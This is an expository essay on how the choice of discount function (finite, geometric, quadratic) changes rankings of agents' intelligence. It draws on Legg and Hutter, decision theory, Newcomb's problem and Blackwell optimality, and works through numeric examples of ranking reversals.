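# Comparing the intelligence of agents that discount the future differently

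## Agents, rewards and discount functions

Many definitions of intelligence, for people and for machines, tie it to how well an agent achieves its goals. An agent's results vary over time, so combining them into a single score requires a rule for weighing early results against late ones. Economists and computer scientists express this rule as a discount function, a list of weights that sets how much a reward counts depending on when it arrives. Agents with different discount functions can make different choices in the same circumstances, and judges with different discount functions can score the same agent differently. Comparing the intelligence of such agents therefore requires either a common standard for weighing time or a method that does not need one.

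*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares two agents on the same task. One earns a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other averages 0.2 over the first 80 cycles, while it tries things out, and earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. Legg and Hutter say that which agent is more intelligent depends on how much near rewards count relative to distant ones.

### Agents and environments

An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. In each numbered cycle, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and then the agent chooses an action. A reward is a number, here always between 0 and 1, that indicates how good the agent's situation is. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents which learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter adopt it because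 they cannot assume that every agent understands language. Rewards can guide an agent without language, just as an experimenter can reward a dog for the right behaviour without explaining the task.

Their small example is the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will come up heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, and the way the coins land is the observation. The environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out.

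A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from its history, which is the full record of its actions, observations and rewards. In the Two Coins Game, "always guess 1" is a policy that ignores the history. It is the best policy if the coins are fair, because one head turns up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. A more complicated policy is to count the heads and change the guess if the coins look biased. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing for most purposes. This is convenient because only behaviour earns reward, but it hides the fact that two agents can discount the future quite differently and still follow the same policy. With fair coins, for example, a guess has no effect on later cycles, so a patient agent and an impatient one will both always guess 1.

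Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists, including Alfred Binet and David Wechsler, and looked for what they had in common. Their resulting informal definition was: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The requirement of a wide range excludes narrow specialists such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed, while Garry Kasparov would have remained a formidable player.

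The definition does not specify how soon the agent must achieve its goals. Legg and Hutter face this problem when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but cannot yet do many things an adult can. They treat immediate success at a hard problem as a sign of experience more than of intelligence. Success in the very long run may not take much intelligence either, since an agent that tries a vast number of solutions may eventually find the right one. They settle on learning as quickly as the problem allows as the mark of intelligence, which is reasonable but provides no rule for trading a reward now against a reward later.

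### Weights, value and horizon

A discount function supplies the rule. It is a list of weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, one for each cycle, where w_k says how much a reward in cycle k counts. If r_k is the reward in cycle k, the value of a policy in an environment is

V = E(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …),

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might do. It is usual to scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Value is then a weighted average of the rewards, and it too lies between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which of two policies has the higher value. Scaling is therefore harmless as long as one list of weights applies to both.

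*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) contains a table of common discount functions and their properties. Three of them are enough here.

| Discount function | Weight in cycle k (unscaled) | Total weight from cycle k on | Horizon at cycle k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | m − k + 1 |
| Geometric | γ^k, with γ below 1 | γ^k/(1 − γ) | 1/(1 − γ) |
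| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k + 1 |

The horizon in the last column is the total remaining weight divided by the current weight. It measures roughly how many cycles ahead still matter. With a lifetime m of 100 cycles and γ = 0.95, the three horizons are 100, 20 and 2 cycles at cycle 1, and 21, 20 and 81 cycles at cycle 80.

Finite weights are equal for all cycles up to the last one, so the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. Someone has to fix the end in advance, and Hutter objects that the lifetime is often unknown, partly because people tend to run a system for longer if it performs well.

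Geometric weights shrink by the same factor γ, the discount factor, in every cycle, and a higher γ makes the agent more patient. In Legg and Hutter's example, γ is 0.95, so a reward of 0.7 counts 0.7 × 0.95^10, or about 0.42, when it is ten cycles ahead, and just over 0.004 when it is a hundred cycles ahead. These figures are unscaled. The unscaled weights add up to 19, so the reward ten cycles ahead contributes about 0.022 after scaling. The horizon is 20 cycles at every age. About 36% of the total weight lies beyond the twentieth cycle, so a long stretch of good rewards there can still decide a choice, and Legg and Hutter's statement that such an agent will not plan further ahead than its horizon is a little too strong. Still, for any fixed horizon, some task calls for a longer one. In their example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

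Quadratic weights depend on the agent's age, counted from cycle 1. They start steep, with half of all the weight on the first cycle, and flatten as the agent gets older, so the agent looks ahead about as far as it is old. Hutter finds this attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale beforehand. He adds that people aged k years seldom plan more than perhaps the next k years of their lives.

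Papers define "effective horizon" differently. Hutter calls the ratio in the table the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the number of cycles after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. For γ = 0.95, this is 14. Legg and Hutter use "effective horizon" for 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for the same γ. The two measures behave similarly for the discount functions above, and only the ratio matters below.

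A biased version of the Two Coins Game shows how much an agent's value can depend on the weights. Suppose each coin lands heads 90% of the time, so that two heads turn up 81% of the time and one head 18% of the time. An agent that guesses 1 for ten cycles, then notices the bias and guesses 2 from then on, has an expected reward of 0.18 in each of the first ten cycles and 0.81 in each later one. Its value at the start is about 0.75 with finite weights over 100 cycles, 0.56 with geometric weights at γ = 0.95, and 0.24 with quadratic weights. The quadratic value is so low because ten elevenths of the weight falls on the first ten cycles, before the agent changes its guess.

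### Why an endless future needs weights

For a task with a natural end, such as a game of chess, one can simply add up the rewards. This can fail when an agent goes on indefinitely. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, "always guess 1" earns 0.5 per cycle on average and "always guess 0" earns 0.25. Over an infinite future both totals are infinite, so the plain sum cannot rank the better policy above the worse one. Lattimore and Hutter give this as one reason for discounting. The other is that a plain sum gives rewards the same weight whenever they arrive.

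If the weights have a finite total and no reward exceeds 1, the weighted sum is finite too. Weights that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite total, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. The weights in hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe how people behave, also have an infinite total. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t cycles away the weight 1/(1 + κt), where a smaller κ means more farsightedness. Lattimore and Hutter make the total finite by raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1.

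Discounting thus keeps the sum of rewards finite and also sets a preference between earlier and later rewards, as Legg and Hutter observe. The need for a finite sum doesn't determine that preference. The sum is finite with a γ of 0.5 or 0.999, but the horizon is 2 cycles in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so choosing between them requires a reason other than finiteness. There are also ways to get a finite number without a discount function. Legg and Hutter's formal measure drops it and admits only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, and other authors use the long-run average reward per cycle.

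### Impatience and risk

A later reward might count for less for several reasons, which do not all bear on intelligence in the same way. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) separate two ideas that economists had often conflated. They use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will come. They use "time preference" only for the preference for having the same benefit sooner, which economists usually call "pure time preference" when they want to exclude everything else.

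The distinction goes back at least to 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae wrote that people save less where life is uncertain, and gave sailors and soldiers as examples of free spenders. He listed the excitement of a pleasure within reach and the discomfort of putting it off separately from this uncertainty. Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model of 1937 combined all such motives into a single number, the rate of pure time preference ρ. A person in the model gives well-being k periods ahead the weight (1/(1+ρ))^k. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of well-being weighted in this way. Frederick and colleagues attributed the model's rapid success to its simplicity and its similarity to the formula for compound interest.

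Samuelson's weights are geometric weights in another notation, with γ = 1/(1+ρ). A γ of 0.95, for example, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.053, or 5.3% per cycle. Economists call ρ the discount rate, but Legg and Hutter, like some others in reinforcement learning, use that name for γ. A "high discount rate" therefore means impatience in economics but patience in Legg and Hutter's usage.

Risk of death can produce the same weights as impatience, which Lattimore and Hutter mention as a justification for geometric discounting. An agent that weighs all cycles equally but has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step will still be alive k steps from now with probability γ^k. Since it collects a reward only if it is alive, the expected value of a reward k steps away is γ^k times the reward. An immortal agent with pure time preference γ gives that reward the same weight. At γ = 0.95, the mortal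 agent faces a 5% risk of death per step and can expect to live about 20 cycles, counting the present one. This expected lifetime equals its horizon.

An agent that discounts future rewards because it might die and an immortal agent that prefers early rewards may choose alike in every situation, but only the first relies on a claim about the world. If its true risk of death is 1% and it acts as though the risk were 5%, it has made an error that more information would correct. Whoever compares the agents also has to avoid counting the risk of death twice. If the environment already models death as a chance that all further rewards are zero, the expected rewards include the risk, and weights that include it again will overstate it.

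An agent's behaviour alone is a poor guide to why it discounts the future. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare discounting across economics, biology, psychology and machine learning, and trace it to three origins: impatience itself, the risk of never collecting the reward, and a change in the standard that gives the reward its worth, as when inflation erodes a sum of money. They report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals. Impatience may not account for the whole gap, because there are hazards other than death and because, as they show, a reward that grows more slowly with waiting leads to the same choices as a steeper discount.

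An artificial agent's γ may also express nobody's preference. Economists treat the discount factor as a basic fact about what a person wants, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), while in reinforcement learning it is often a setting that the user tunes. A γ below 1 makes the standard learning calculation converge on a single answer. A γ very close to 1 can make training slow and unstable, because estimates of distant rewards vary so much. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes this difficulty alongside the more familiar interpretations of γ as time preference and as an allowance for not knowing when the task will end. A designer who wants the highest final score in a long game may still train the agent with γ = 0.99 because training works better that way.

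## What a definition of intelligence takes over from decision theory

One simple definition of intelligence is the ability to make good decisions, so a perfectly intelligent agent makes the best possible decisions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian mention a 1983 proposal to define AI as the computational study of rational behaviour, which in effect equates rational behaviour with intelligence. On the standard account in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent.

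This account cannot rank agents until someone specifies beliefs about the environment, a utility function, an attitude to risk, a rule for cases where others predict the agent's choice, a limit on computing resources, and weights for different times. Changing any one of these can change which agent counts as best.

### Beliefs and goals

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), decision theory formally solves the problem of acting rationally in an uncertain world when the true probabilities are known. Agents rarely know them, and accounts of perfect rationality differ on how much an agent should know. The "economic man" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* perfectly foresees the consequences of each option, while Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent only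 has to act well given its own beliefs.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and nothing for "No". By the 13th round, a sensible player will answer "Yes" every time, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. An evaluator who took the gun into account would rank "No" higher, but Legg and Hutter consider only what the player could have known, so they call "Yes" the most intelligent choice, though not the most successful one.

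Judging agents by a single known environment has another drawback. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for any agent and any one deterministic environment, some other agent earns exactly the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. To distinguish an agent that learns from one that replays fixed actions, the evaluator has to spread probability over many environments, and there is more than one way to do so. The same problem arises when an intelligence test includes a question such as which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, which follows the simpler pattern, but a fourth-degree polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter similarly favour simpler environments, although which environments count as simple depends partly on the reference computer they use to describe them.

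The utility function makes at least as much difference. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, imagine an agent that is a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent's utility might be 1 while one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives and 0 afterwards, or it might be the number of cells that are on in the whole grid. An agent that shields its heart and stays small does better than one that fills the grid but loses its heart under the first utility function, and worse under the second. The units of utility are also arbitrary, which makes it hard to compare agents with different goals. Reinforcement learning avoids much of this difficulty because the environment issues the rewards, so all agents in the same environment have the same goal.

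### Attitude to risk

Suppose a cautious agent always takes a sure reward of 0.5, and a gambling agent always takes a 55% chance of a reward of 1, or else nothing. The expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.55, so an evaluator who goes by expected reward ranks the gambler first. An evaluator who values each reward at its square root ranks the cautious agent first, because the sure reward is then worth about 0.71 and the gamble still only 0.55. An evaluator who goes by the worst case also ranks the cautious agent first.

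Decision theorists usually treat the attitude to risk as part of the utility function, as with the square root here, but someone still has to choose that function. The formula for value given earlier makes this choice by using the expected reward itself as the score, so a reward of 1 counts exactly twice as much as a reward of 0.5.

The weights an agent gives to different times affect how much its attitude to risk matters. If the gambler faces a fresh, independent draw in every cycle, good and bad luck partly cancel out. The standard deviation of its weighted total, which measures the typical distance from the expected 0.55, is about 0.05 with equal weights over 100 cycles, 0.08 with geometric weights at γ = 0.95, and 0.27 with quadratic weights. The risk is largest with quadratic weights because half the total depends on a single draw.

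Alexander found a different role for risk by comparing an agent with a copy that quits once its total reward reaches 1. After quitting, the copy skips every turn and earns nothing more. If rewards are never negative, the original can't end up with less than the copy in any environment, so evaluators can agree that it is at least as good, whatever their attitude to risk. If rewards can be negative, the original may reach 1 and then lose it. Suppose playing on brings its total to 5 in nine environments out of ten and to −20 in the tenth. The original averages 2.5 and the copy always gets 1, so a risk-neutral evaluator prefers the original and a sufficiently risk-averse one prefers the copy. Alexander concludes that when rewards can be negative, the relative intelligence of agents ought to depend on how risk-averse we are. He expects risk aversion to be only one of many hidden parameters underlying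 intelligence.

Risk can matter even without negative rewards, as the choice between a sure 0.5 and the gamble shows. In Alexander's case, negative rewards remove a guarantee that would otherwise make the evaluator's attitude to risk irrelevant.

### Choices that others predict

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already acted, and the agent knows all this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that two principles of good choice conflict here, and that causal and evidential decision theory reach different conclusions.

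Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing one of $11,000, so the agent should take one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. The choice can't change the contents, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent should take both.

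An evaluator who ranks agents by average winnings will put the one-boxer higher, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. A defender of two-boxing can accept these figures and reply that the predictor enriches people of a certain type. Given what was in the boxes, only the two-boxers took all the money available, since every one-boxer left $1,000 behind. The two sides disagree about which comparison measures the quality of a decision, so more results would not settle the dispute.

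*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" if the agent's action is evidence about things the action doesn't cause. It also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and one holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take just that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the million knows what both boxes contain and can gain another $1,000 by taking both. But agents inclined to take both will seldom see the million. An evaluator therefore also has to decide whether to judge the choice at that moment or the policy that led to it.

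The usual set-up of reinforcement learning excludes such cases. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) makes this point about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. The environment's outputs can depend on AIXI's past actions but not on the policy behind them. The paper adds that critics consider AIXI unrealistic because of this restriction. Legg and Hutter define environments in the same way, so their measure doesn't require a position on Newcomb's problem, but it also can't rank agents by how they handle it.

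### Limits on computing

Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents don't exist in any non-trivial environment, because computing the best action takes time. They contrast perfect rationality with "calculative rationality", the ability to eventually make the choice that would have been right when the agent started thinking. A chess program with this ability will find the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. Making the agent choose how long to think doesn't fully solve the problem, because that choice also takes time and can be harder than the original one.

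One alternative is to define intelligence as bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on its machine in its task environment. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says this idea is attractive because a solution is guaranteed to exist. A finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them, or a small group tied for best, will do better than the rest.

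The best program depends on the machine. Suppose program A needs ten million steps to find a winning move, while program B needs ten thousand steps to find a move that wins 60% of the time. If the time limit allows one million steps, A runs out of time and B is the better player. On a machine twenty times faster, A finishes in time and always wins.

Orseau and Ring write Russell's criterion as a formula. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the possible environments, the value of a policy π is

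V(π) = p(q₁)·u(h(π, q₁)) + p(q₂)·u(h(π, q₂)) + …,

where p is the probability of an environment, h is the history that results when the policy acts in it, and u is the utility of that history. The best agent is the one with the highest V among the policies that the machine can run. The formula contains beliefs in p, goals in u, and a resource limit in the set of policies allowed to compete.

Legg and Hutter think that a definition of intelligence should not include a resource limit. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human. They treat efficiency as a separate and important quality. This fairly describes how people use the word "intelligence", but the agent that scores highest on their measure is AIXI, which, as Orseau and Ring point out, would compute forever without acting if someone built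 it. Russell's criterion is more useful to a designer choosing a program for an actual machine.

Orseau and Ring go further than Russell by making the agent part of its environment. The environment stores the agent's program, can alter it, and carries out all its computations. The environment therefore determines how much computing the agent gets, so no separate time limit is needed. The only explicit limit is on the length of the initial program, which represents the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. An environment that contains the agent's program can also give different rewards depending on which agent it contains. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. Their measure still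 needs a utility function and a list of weights over time, which must both come from outside it.

### What is particular to time

Evidence can correct beliefs, as when an agent in the Two Coins Game notices that the coins are biased. A computing limit is a fact about a machine that someone can check. But if a discount function expresses a preference, no observation could show it to be wrong. Suppose the agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle has a γ of 0.5 and watches the exploring agent earn 1.0 in every cycle after the 80th. It learns that exploration eventually earns more in this environment, but it can accept this and still take its 0.9, because less than a trillionth of a trillionth of its total discount weight falls after cycle 80.

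Goals and attitudes to risk may also be preferences that no evidence can refute, but an evaluator can deal with both conveniently. If the environment issues the rewards, all the agents have the same goal. Expected reward is a neutral standard for risk because it neither favours nor penalises uncertainty. Time has no equally convenient neutral standard if the future is endless. Equal positive weights for all cycles add up to infinity, and a long-run average treats the cycles alike only by giving no weight to any finite stretch of them. This is why Legg and Hutter are dissatisfied with geometric discounting. They want a single definition of intelligence, and in their view geometric discounting turns the problem of weighing near rewards against distant ones into a free parameter.

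Russell and Subramanian partly avoid this problem by constructing programs that are optimal however utility depends on time. They use a weaker sense of "optimal" that ignores constant factors in speed, as classical complexity theory does, so two programs can both qualify even if one is several times slower than the other. Their approach suits cases where an answer loses value as the agent takes longer to find it, but it doesn't compare an agent that earns rewards steadily with one that gives up early rewards for better ones later.

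### Definitions that do not appeal to optimality

A critic might reply that these difficulties come from defining intelligence by optimal decisions, and that other definitions are available. In Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, W. F. Dearborn defines intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and H. Woodrow defines it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Neither definition mentions a best action or a discount function.

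Measuring learning speed, however, requires setting a level of reward for the agent to reach. The exploring agent takes 80 cycles to reach a reward of either 0.9 or 0.95 per cycle, while the steady agent reaches 0.9 at once and never reaches 0.95. An evaluator could instead measure skill acquisition as an agent's skill after a given amount of practice. The exploring agent then looks poor after 40 cycles and excellent after 100. In both cases, the evaluator chooses a time scale indirectly, by setting the required level or the amount of practice.

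Legg and Hutter recognise this when they discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, which they call "a question of time scale". The psychologist Raymond Cattell separated "fluid" intelligence, the ability to deal flexibly with new problems, from "crystallized" intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. An adolescent may match an adult on the first and fall short on the second. This distinction explains why people disagree about the child, but a test of fluid intelligence still has to last some length of time. On an unfamiliar task, an adult may do better after an hour, thanks to related experience, while the child may do better after ten years. Legg and Hutter's own criterion, learning as quickly as the problem allows, settles the comparison only if one of them is ahead throughout.

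Standard intelligence tests, such as the Stanford-Binet and Raven's matrices, pose one-off problems and measure what a person can do when tested. They do not directly measure learning, so they need no discount function. Legg and Hutter object that someone with a great capacity to learn but little education may do badly on such tests. They prefer dynamic tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each attempt and the person adapts. The tester then has to decide how many attempts to allow and how much weight to give the early ones.

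Text compression can test intelligence without rewards. Compressing text well requires predicting it well, and the score is the average number of bits per character. In 2007, Legg and Hutter put this score at about 1.5 for the best programs and 1 for humans. The average counts every character in the text equally and nothing after it, as finite weights do. A program that learns as it reads may therefore lose to a fixed program on a short text and beat it on a long one.

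W. D. Smith's definition, which Legg and Hutter also review, avoids choosing a time scale by treating an agent's intelligence as a curve of its cumulative score over time instead of a single number. In the running example, the steady agent has about 90 points after 100 cycles and the exploring agent has 36. After 1,000 cycles, they have 900 and 936. The curves show both results, but they don't rank the two agents overall because neither curve stays above the other.

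Another option is to define intelligence by how an agent works inside. R. R. Gudwin, for example, recommends examining a system's architecture because he considers its behaviour insufficient evidence of intelligence. Such a definition need not involve a time scale. But calling one architecture more intelligent than another requires a reason, and if the reason is that it achieves more, the evaluator still has to say over what period.

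## How the choice of discounting reverses a ranking

Suppose one evaluator scores both the steady agent and the exploring agent with the same discount function. The agents' own preferences don't matter, because only the evaluator weighs the rewards they earn. The steady agent earns 0.9 in every cycle. In Legg and Hutter's version of the example, it needs a little time to find this reward, but we omit that delay to keep the arithmetic simple. The exploring agent earns 0.2 in each of cycles 1 to 80 and 1.0 in every later cycle.

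### Where the exploring agent overtakes

With equal weights, the evaluator adds up the rewards. The exploring agent receives 0.7 less per cycle than the steady agent for the first 80 cycles, which puts it 56 behind. It then gains 0.1 per cycle, so it needs another 560 cycles to catch up. Both agents have a total of 576 after cycle 640, and the exploring agent leads from then on. The evaluator therefore prefers the steady agent for any lifetime shorter than 640 cycles and the exploring agent for any longer finite one.

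With geometric weights, the first 80 cycles carry a share 1 − γ^80 of the total weight and all later cycles carry the remaining γ^80. The value of the exploring agent is

V = 0.2(1 − γ^80) + 1.0γ^80 = 0.2 + 0.8γ^80.

The steady agent's value is 0.9 for every γ, because the scaled weights add up to 1. The exploring agent scores higher if γ^80 exceeds 0.875, which requires a γ above about 0.9983, or a horizon longer than about 600 cycles. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 cycles, slightly longer than the exploration, and the exploring agent scores only 0.56. Compared with the steady agent, it loses seven times as much in each cycle of exploration as it gains in each later cycle, so the horizon has to be about 7.5 times as long as the exploration.

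This ratio stays nearly the same if the exploration takes longer, so an agent that explores for 800 cycles would need a horizon of about 6,000. An evaluator with γ = 0.999 would therefore rank the steady agent below one that explores for 80 cycles but above one that explores for 800. Legg and Hutter's objection that every fixed horizon is too short for some task applies to evaluators as well as to agents.

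With quadratic weights, the total weight from cycle 81 on is 1/81, so the exploring agent scores 0.2 × 80/81 + 1/81, or about 0.21. Even if exploration took only one cycle, the agent would score 0.6 and still lose, because half the weight falls on cycle 1.

The result changes if the evaluator starts scoring later. Hutter defines the value from any cycle k onwards by ignoring all earlier rewards and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. With quadratic weights and k no higher than 81, the share of the weight after cycle 80 is k/81. The exploring agent's value is then 0.2 + 0.8k/81, which is 0.891 from cycle 70 and 0.901 from cycle 71. It wins from cycle 71 onwards, even though it still has ten poor cycles ahead. If the exploration took 800 cycles, the switch would come at cycle 701, again about seven eighths of the way through. With quadratic weights, the evaluator doesn't have to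 choose a horizon, but the ranking depends on when scoring begins.

| Evaluator's weights | Steady agent | Exploring agent | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal over 100 cycles | 0.90 | 0.36 | Steady |
| Equal over 1,000 cycles | 0.90 | 0.94 | Exploring |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 | Steady |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 | Steady |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Exploring |
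| Quadratic, from cycle 1 | 0.900 | 0.210 | Steady |
| Quadratic, from cycle 71 | 0.900 | 0.901 | Exploring |

### More patience can reverse a ranking twice

In the running example, patient evaluators favour one agent and impatient evaluators the other. This pattern holds when one agent is ahead early and the other is ahead from some cycle on, but not for every pair of agents. Suppose agent A earns 0.2, 0 and 0.5 in three cycles, agent B earns 0, 0.65 and 0, and neither earns anything afterwards.

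A very impatient evaluator (γ = 0.3) gives little weight to anything after the first cycle, where only A earns a reward, so A ranks higher, with an unscaled value of 0.245 to B's 0.195. A moderately patient evaluator (γ = 0.65) gives the second cycle enough weight for B's reward of 0.65 to put B ahead, with 0.423 to A's 0.411. A very patient evaluator (γ = 0.9) comes close to adding up the rewards without discounting, so A ranks higher again, with 0.605 to B's 0.585, because its total reward of 0.7 is higher than B's 0.65.

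The exact thresholds come from subtracting B's value from A's:

0.2 − 0.65γ + 0.5γ² = 0.5(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8).

This polynomial has roots at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. It is negative between them, where B wins, and positive on either side, where A wins. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have changes of sign. The coefficients here are the differences between the agents' rewards in each cycle, so the ranking can reverse at most as many times as the lead in reward switches between the agents. Their signs are plus, minus, plus, which allows two roots. For the steady and exploring agents, the difference in scaled value is 0.8γ^80 − 0.7, which has one change of sign and therefore only one threshold.

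A ranking that is the same at a low and a high γ can still reverse in between, so an evaluator who is unsure about γ can't rely on checking only those two values. In this example, A ranks first at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, but B is better at every γ from just above 0.5 to just below 0.8.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at values of γ chosen in advance. One policy earns a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards. The other earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, so its unscaled value is r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through any chosen points, so they pick rewards that make this value cross 1 at exactly the chosen values of γ. For example, with five rewards, the ranking can reverse at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

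Some rewards in such constructions are negative or larger than 1, but they can be replaced with rewards between 0 and 1 without changing the thresholds. Only the difference between the two agents' rewards in each cycle affects the ranking, so the evaluator can give that difference to the agent that earned more in that cycle, give the other agent zero, and divide all the rewards by the largest difference.

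### How γ divides into intervals

The number of reversals has no general limit, but it is finite for any one finite Markov decision process (finite MDP), a common type of environment. A finite MDP has a finite number of states and a finite number of actions available in each. An action earns a reward and moves the agent to a next state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action.

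The running example can be written as a finite MDP. The agent can either stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.9 per cycle, or take 80 steps with a reward of 0.2 each to reach a state that gives 1.0 per cycle forever. It can also turn back at any step and receive 0.9 per cycle from then on.

In *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and He (2026) state the general result, which they describe as well known. For any finite MDP, finitely many points divide the range of γ from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the set of optimal policies is the same throughout each interval. A policy is optimal here if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

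The proof goes back to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell. For any γ, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. Only finitely many policies do this, for example eight if there are three states with two actions each. Each policy's values satisfy one linear equation per state, in which the state's value equals its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that may follow. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio, so it is zero at only finitely many points unless it is zero everywhere. Between those points, the ranking of the two policies in that state cannot change. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, the total number of thresholds is also finite.

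The optimal policies therefore stop changing once γ exceeds a last threshold. A policy that remains optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal.

Some dividing points mark only a tie. In another example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, the first of three actions is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. The third action matches the first at γ = 3/4 and is worse everywhere else. An evaluator would therefore call the first and third actions optimal at 3/4 but reject the third at 0.74 or 0.76.

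Values change continuously with γ, so two agents have equal values at the γ where their ranking reverses. An evaluator whose γ is slightly wrong near this threshold will misrank only agents that are nearly tied. With γ = 0.998, for example, the exploring agent scores 0.88 and the steady agent scores 0.90. Such an error matters little if the evaluator just wants an agent that earns well. But if two evaluators use very different values of γ, such as 0.95 and 0.999, they may disagree about agents whose scores are far apart.

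The proof relies on expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that it fails for evaluators who care about risk. The best policy for such an evaluator may take different actions in the same state at different times, and there are infinitely many policies of that kind.

The number of states also has to be finite. One of Hutter's examples has a reward of 1 for one cycle, 0 for two cycles, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. A finite MDP without chance cannot produce this sequence, because keeping track of ever longer runs takes ever more states. An agent that earns these rewards has a value of about 0.503 at a horizon of 200 cycles, 0.498 at 400 and 0.503 at 800, while an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle always has a value of 0.5. Doubling the horizon has almost the same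 effect as swapping the ones and zeros, so the ranking keeps reversing as γ approaches 1 and there is no last threshold. The differences are tiny, but an evaluator who only wants to know which agent is better will not get a stable answer by raising γ.

### Where scoring starts

With quadratic weights, the exploring agent scores lower than the steady agent when scoring starts at cycle 1 and higher when it starts at cycle 71. The ranking also reverses with geometric weights and a fixed γ, so the reversal doesn't require weights that flatten with age, as the quadratic ones do. At γ = 0.99, the exploring agent scores 0.56 from cycle 1 and 0.92 from cycle 71, and it outscores the steady agent if scoring starts at cycle 68 or later.

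The ranking reverses even though the evaluator's preferences stay the same. By cycle 68, the exploring agent has finished most of its exploration, and an evaluator who starts there ignores those earlier cycles but still counts the benefit. The steady agent, which hasn't explored, would need the full 80 cycles if it began now. The later comparison measures how well placed each agent is at cycle 68, which partly reflects what it did before.

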